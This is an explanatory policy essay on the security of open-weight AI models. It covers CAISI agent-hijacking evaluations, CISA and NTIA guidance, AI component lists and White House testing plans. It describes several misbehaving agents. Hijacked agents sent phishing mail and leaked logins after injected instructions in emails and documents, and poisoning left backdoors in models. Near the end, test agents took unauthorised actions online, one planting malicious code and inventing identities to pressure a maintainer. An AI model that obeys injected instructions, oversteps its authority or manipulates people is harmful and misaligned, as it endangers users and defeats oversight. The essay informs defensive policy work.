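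The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

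A utility can't tell from a ratio how often its own agent would fail. The Secretary of Commerce also gave the evaluation a political message, announcing that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The gap doesn't show that open weights cause the weakness, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights.

Newer results suggest that developers of open-weight models can do much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of the public attacks in its test hijacked this Chinese open-weight model. CAISI used the most effective of 31 such attacks against each model, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI's software also devised new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI's praise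 for a Chinese model also makes its earlier criticism of DeepSeek easier to trust.

CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. Safeguards therefore won't stop a criminal deployer. The utility doesn't want to make its own agent easier to hijack, so it will keep the protection, and Cable and Black's optimism looks justified in that case.

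No developer can promise safe outputs. In a public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. Nobody can therefore fully meet a responsibility to "ensure" safety, but developers could meet a duty to test for known attacks and publish the results. Outsiders can also run such tests without the training data. The tests are much less useful against backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

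Cable and Black also want companies to help maintain the open models they build on. In October 2024, CISA was still looking for ways to bring this about for ordinary open-source software, and the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2024) took up its question of how to encourage companies to contribute fixes. Fixes are harder to contribute to models. If the utility discovers an invoice that hijacks its agent, it can't send the developer a corrected line of code, but it can send the invoice so that the developer can train against it and publish new weights. If the utility had fine-tuned its old copy, it would then have to fine-tune the new one and test it again.

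### From the developer's duty to the buyer's caution

CISA published a new guide for federal civilian agencies, *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, on 30 July 2026 (Open Source For You, *CISA Releases Federal Guidance, C4 Framework For Open Source Software*, 2026). In it, CISA encourages agencies to contribute security fixes to the projects they use. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, the guide's section on AI says agencies should check whether they can see enough of an "open source" AI system's training data and training process before they deploy it. If they can't, they should treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage the risk more strictly.

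The reasoning is close to that of the 2024 post, since in both cases users can't check a model whose training data is hidden. In 2024 the missing data gave the developer a responsibility that CISA couldn't enforce, but by 2026 it had become a reason for the buyer to be careful, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation. The guide doesn't forbid such models, and the water utility, which isn't a federal agency, may ignore it. If the utility followed the guide, it might keep the model off the network that runs the pumps and have staff check every work order.

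CISA also tells agencies to approach "open source" AI differently from other open-source software. It reasons that a developer can satisfy an open-source licence for AI without disclosing enough for anyone to judge whether the system deserves trust, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. Black, who had left the agency, praised the guide, especially its advice on the risks of putting unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks. She still called ordinary open-source software the safest and most cost-effective basis for large public infrastructure when people use it responsibly and maintain it together.

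To follow this advice, a buyer needs a way to learn how a developer made a model. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which CISA takes part, published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain. The list has 50 elements in seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, passed the list on to its members within days. Its *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026) said that tracking AI supply chains would matter more as members adopted AI tools.

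Several of the elements would help the utility in the example. It could check its first download against the hash of the weights. The model's lineage shows whether the developer fine-tuned it from an earlier model, from which it might have inherited a backdoor. For each dataset, the list includes a hash, the origin, the collection method and the later processing. If researchers later found that someone had poisoned a widely used dataset, the utility could learn from its records within minutes whether its model had trained on that dataset.

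All of this depends on developers filling in the form, and the elements are not mandatory. A signature shows that nobody has altered the document since its author signed it, but CISA notes that accuracy and completeness need other checks. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), said that the minimum elements "create visibility" but "do not create assurance". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that the list is not enough without tools such as vulnerability scanners, which look for flaws that somebody has already reported. An honest developer would correctly enter "web crawling" as the collection method for the poisoned maintenance pages, but that would not help the utility find them.

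## The NTIA report, the post's reception and later US policy

NTIA had to advise the president on whether the government should let developers publish the weights of powerful models at all. That question comes before any use of component lists or hijacking tests, which help only after a developer has decided to release a model. NTIA's report came out on 30 July 2024, a day after CISA's post, and recommended no restriction for the time being. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, quoted NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, who recalled "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and said the report took "a more balanced view".

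### The three conditions for marginal risk

Most commenters had asked for marginal risk as the standard. NTIA turned the idea into a test with three conditions, and a risk counts as marginal only if it meets all of them:

1. Open weights make the risk greater than it would be with closed models of the same kind.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the executive order's definition.
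3. The risk comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above the models that anyone can already download.

For example, a new open-weight model might write convincing phishing emails. The risk fails the first condition if a closed chatbot writes them just as readily, the second if a template copied from the internet fools as many people, and the third if last year's open-weight model was equally good. NTIA applies the third condition only to proposals for restricting weights, because a restriction can't affect files that people have already downloaded.

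Applied to one release at a time, the third condition can miss gradual increases in risk. If every new open-weight model were 5% better at hacking than the one before, no single release would add much, but after fifteen releases the ability would have doubled. NTIA partly avoids this by comparing a set of future models with the existing ones. It also warns that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't by itself make it wise to distribute another. But it doesn't say how large the set should be or what date to use for the baseline, and a developer who wants to publish will prefer a recent date.

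The second condition depends on a model's size, which NTIA admitted is a poor guide. NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B falls below it, yet beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

### Applying the test to cyberattacks

NTIA's discussion of hacking gives some support to the first condition. Modifying an open-weight model may be more practical than bypassing a closed model's safeguards. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. It also mentions that a trick for getting past Llama 2's refusals worked on GPT-4 and Claude, both closed models. Publishing one model's weights can therefore make other companies' closed models less safe, which a side-by-side comparison of open and closed models would not show.

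The second condition was harder to meet in 2024. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so NTIA thought AI might continue that trend without changing it much. Hackers with methods that already worked might not bother to learn new ones. There was some evidence of real misuse, but NTIA was inconsistent about its strength. The main text says Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, while an endnote says it "has already helped" them design tools to do this.

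NTIA had almost no evidence on the third condition, since nobody could test models that didn't exist yet. It concluded that the marginal risk for cybersecurity "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It expected the largest near-term effect to be in phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

NTIA weighed this against some benefits for defenders. A company can adapt an open-weight model to detect intrusions and run it on sensitive logs without sending them to a supplier. Security testers who simulate real attacks also need lawful access to models as capable as those attackers use.

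The test is easier to apply to the models of 2026. Kimi K3 got further through a simulated network attack than the previous best open-weight model, so its release met the third condition. It probably met the second too, because it could attempt work that Metasploit users have to do themselves. (Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored below a rival open model on its developer's own hacking test, so by that measure it added little.) The first condition is harder to judge, because closed American models got further still, but their suppliers can watch for abuse and close accounts. NTIA's test includes no method for weighing a weaker model that nobody can withdraw against a stronger one that its supplier can.

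### Three options and a plan

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the field and prepare to respond, or accept openness and perhaps promote it.

Restriction could mean an outright ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences, or compulsory staged release. NTIA recognised that restricting models trained on biological data might make it harder to design a weapon. But it expected broad restrictions to slow safety research, drive talent and investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. A restriction on large models would also miss one of the worst existing harms, because people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with open models far below the 10-billion-parameter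 threshold.

The government could promote openness through subsidies or purchasing rules. NTIA thought this would help small businesses and academic researchers, but that a hands-off policy would leave the government less able to understand the risks as they developed.

The NTIA report recommended monitoring in three steps. Officials would first collect evidence through research, audits and tests, including tests of the leading closed models, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. They would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds set in advance. One measure was the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability's appearance in a closed model and in an open one. If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government would restrict access to models or act in some other way.

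An appendix illustrates the method with a weapon built with a model's help. Officials ask how much training the builder needs and how hard the materials are to get. If building the weapon takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the suggested response is to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the suggested response is to consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build it even though the materials are already heavily regulated, the only suggested response is to restrict the models.

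NTIA offers no such grid for hacking, and one would be harder to draw up because a hacker needs no materials that the government could restrict. The nearest substitute is to make the targets harder to break into, as CISA proposed.

NTIA warned that monitoring could burden smaller companies and expose trade secrets. It also admitted that the government did not "currently have the capacity" to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so the plan depended on hiring people.

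### What NTIA took from CISA

NTIA and CISA both valued openness, and they also agreed on some ways to reduce risk. NTIA wrote that the most effective way to reduce a risk often lies downstream of the weights, and gave examples such as support for victims and more resilient systems, which Cable and Black also recommend. But NTIA asked how much risk a release adds and when the government might have to stop one, while CISA asked how developers and users should build and maintain models that will be public anyway.

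This matters most for unwanted harms, such as the backdoor that poisoned training data left in the water utility's model. If closed models are equally exposed to poisoning, the backdoor does not meet NTIA's first condition and the analysis excludes it, although the utility's problem is just as serious. CISA's approach addresses that problem but not the risk from a model too dangerous to publish. The two approaches are therefore complementary, and a government could sensibly adopt both.

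NTIA's section on cyberattacks draws directly on CISA's response to the consultation. NTIA says that building a foundation model into an application can introduce unintended vulnerabilities, and that such harms are easier to prevent when the deployer doesn't want them. It quotes the same passage from CISA's response for both statements (notes 65 and 66). In the next sentence, it recommends Secure by Design for both open and closed models.

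The report drew on the response, which NTIA dates to May 2024. The post appeared only a day before the report, too late to have influenced it. Both the post and the report call the point about unwanted harms promising and use the phrase "more readily possible", so they probably took the wording from the response.

CISA's influence on NTIA seems limited. Its distinction takes up a few lines of a long report, and NTIA's three-step plan is built around thresholds and marginal risk, neither of which appears in CISA's post. The passage in the notes also includes CISA's favourable comparison of responsibly developed open models with closed ones, but NTIA itself writes that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

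### How the post was received

The post seems to have received few published replies. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed it among the agency's resources, and the International Foundation for Cultural Property Protection, a body for people who guard museums and libraries, reposted Cable and Black's text on 6 August 2024. The Associated Press covered NTIA's report on the day it came out but didn't mention CISA.

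The most substantial response came from the Open Source Security Foundation, the industry group that had worked with CISA on package repositories. Ramaswami (2024) endorsed the argument in *How We Can Learn from Open Source Software to Address the Challenges*, published on the group's blog that November. He accepted the division between deliberate and unwanted harms and compared it with ordinary software, where a programmer can write a malicious package or accidentally create a serious vulnerability. He wanted industry, universities and government to invest in the whole supply chain of open models, from datasets and data labelling to training software.

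Ramaswami mainly added information about cost, which Cable and Black had not given when they asked companies to contribute. The foundation's Alpha-Omega project, which works on the security of open-source software, had cost over $5 million "just to start", and he said it was addressing only a small part of the problem. Securing models is unlikely to be cheaper, given the cost of retraining one.

An endorsement from a partner organisation is weak evidence that the argument persuaded anyone new. Ramaswami also wrote that CISA's response showed that agencies had "the resources and talent" to address these problems, but many of the skilled staff left within months.

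### CISA loses its open-source staff

Cable left in January 2025, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025), and went on to run a company called Corridor. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he left at the end of the Biden administration, while CyberScoop reports that he left under President Trump, who took office on January 20. Black left when Trump returned to power. Lisa Einstein, CISA's chief AI officer, resigned in February, and Matt Hartman, who had announced Black's appointment, left in May.

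By early June 2025, about 1,000 people had left CISA, nearly a third of its workforce. Many had accepted the government's offers of paid resignation. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) put the loss for the whole year at more than a third and said the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly moved some of the remaining staff to immigration work.

Secure by Design, the post's main remedy for hacking, lost senior staff early. Cable had been one of its three senior advisers, and the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, took the resignation offer in the spring of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme had persuaded more than 250 technology companies to sign a voluntary pledge on matters such as default passwords and security patches. Executives at some of them had objected to the firmer commitments in CISA's first version of the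 pledge and complained that the agency was in effect trying to regulate them. CISA's acting director at the time said the agency still held to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

In June 2026 CyberScoop reported that CISA's best-known open-source hires had all left, and that nobody had seen any sign of activity from the Open-Source Software Security Initiative, a joint federal effort led by the National Cyber Director. Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, replied that the agency had "an immensely talented team" and was speeding up hiring in critical areas. He had earlier named open-source security as a particular concern.

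It is hard to say how much the losses mattered. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program cURL, told CyberScoop that government advisories make little difference and that people forget them within two years. If he is right, the losses did less harm than one would expect from the staff numbers. CISA also kept publishing, and its July 2026 guide was stricter about undisclosed training data than the post had been. Congress salvaged part of the Securing Open Source Software Act, which Cable had worked on. A funding law that Trump signed in April 2026 requires CISA to brief lawmakers on the value of an office for managing open-source software.

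But CISA had become marginal to AI policy just as AI became good at hacking. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source describing the agency as "at the table, not in the game". The administration's draft order on AI security did give CISA a role in coordinating how vulnerabilities are handled, alongside the White House and the National Security Agency.

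### Promoting open models and testing closed ones

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. NTIA had already delivered its report, but the new administration did not have to build the monitoring system the report recommended.

The administration moved closer to actively promoting open models, a policy NTIA had considered but not chosen. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called leading American open models strategically valuable because they might become standards worldwide. On 4 August 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He also argued that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours.

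Cable and Black had also valued open models for competition and innovation, so their conclusion largely survived the change of government, though their reasons for it carried over less. As Nextgov describes it, the administration's case is based on cost, research, privacy and American influence, with little about maintaining models or checking how developers trained them.

The administration did take up testing, though mainly for closed models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order telling national security agencies to devise classified tests to identify models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a release.

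On the day of Cairncross's speech, White House officials met the big AI companies to explain the details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the exemption covered open-weight models from American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua (2026), summarizing American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, said that open-weight models might still face review later if their abilities jumped.

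NTIA had recommended nearly the opposite. It wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. If a government could test only open or only closed models before release, it should test the open ones, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

The exemption looks less careless given the circumstances of August 2026. The closed models were more capable, and NTIA had wanted to test them for early warning of what open models would do next. The open-weight models best at hacking were Chinese, and their developers had little reason to give them to American security agencies before release. The government could still examine those models afterwards, as it did with GLM-5.2. So it probably lost little information through the exemption at first. It would lose much more if an American company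 prepared to publish the weights of a model as capable as the leading closed ones.

The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, Nextgov reported. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm. Developers can change or switch off closed models like these, but open models were only months behind in capability.

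The White House may have reached a similar conclusion. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a report that officials were preparing to include open-weight models in the testing once they matched the most advanced systems. That would bring the policy closer to NTIA's, although testing would remain voluntary and the tests classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework it finalised in August, so outsiders could not check whether it covered open-weight models.
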